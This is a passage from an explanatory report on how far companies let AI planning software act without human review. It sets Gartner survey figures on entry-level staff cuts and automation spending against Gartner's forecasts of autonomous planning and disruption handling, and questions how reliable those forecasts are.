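Companies are also hiring fewer of the people who would become experienced reviewers. In a survey published in February by the research and consulting firm Gartner (2026), 55% of supply chain leaders expected AI agents to reduce their need for entry-level staff. According to newer Gartner figures reported in Gibson's *AI drives supply chain headcount down* (2026), nearly half of supply chains had cut staff over two years, by an average of 10.5%, mainly because of AI. Two-thirds of leaders said the cuts were concentrated at entry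 level.

Reviewing every forecast just to maintain planners' skill would take a lot of time. The monthly random sample that tests the flagging rule would also give planners regular practice at forecasting ordinary products, though nobody seems to have tested how much practice they need to maintain their skill.

### How much planning software decides alone

Large companies have spent heavily on planning software but apparently let it make few decisions on its own. In November and December 2025, Gartner surveyed 243 senior leaders at organizations with annual revenue of at least $500 million. As Gibson (2026) reports in *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth*, 83% of the organizations had spent at least $3 million on automating supply chain planning, including AI, and 51% had spent between $3 million and $10 million.

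These figures measure spending, and a company can spend $3 million on software while a planner still approves every recommendation. The closest figure for autonomy is a Gartner forecast that by 2030 only 5% of organizations with some planning automation will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously. Gartner sees the most potential for autonomy in routine decisions such as replenishment, and expects people to keep deciding on inventory policy and supply network design.

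Gartner (2026) made a much bolder forecast in March, predicting that by 2031, 60% of supply chain disruptions would be resolved without human intervention. The two forecasts count different things, but they are hard to reconcile, because responding to a disruption usually means changing a plan, and a person is most likely to know something the software doesn't during a disruption. *AI to Resolve 60% of Supply Chain Disruptions Without Humans*, a longer account in MHL News, is more cautious about the present and says that immature technology and missing data should "for now, restrict full automation to low-risk decisions".

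Gartner (2025) predicted that 70% of large organizations would use AI-based demand forecasting by 2030, and described "touchless forecasting" without regular human intervention as an opportunity. The 70% covers any use of AI forecasts, whether or not people adjust them. Gartner sells advice to the companies whose behaviour it predicts, and these announcements include no record of how its earlier forecasts turned out. The survey is better evidence than any of the predictions, but it doesn't show how many forecasts planners still change.
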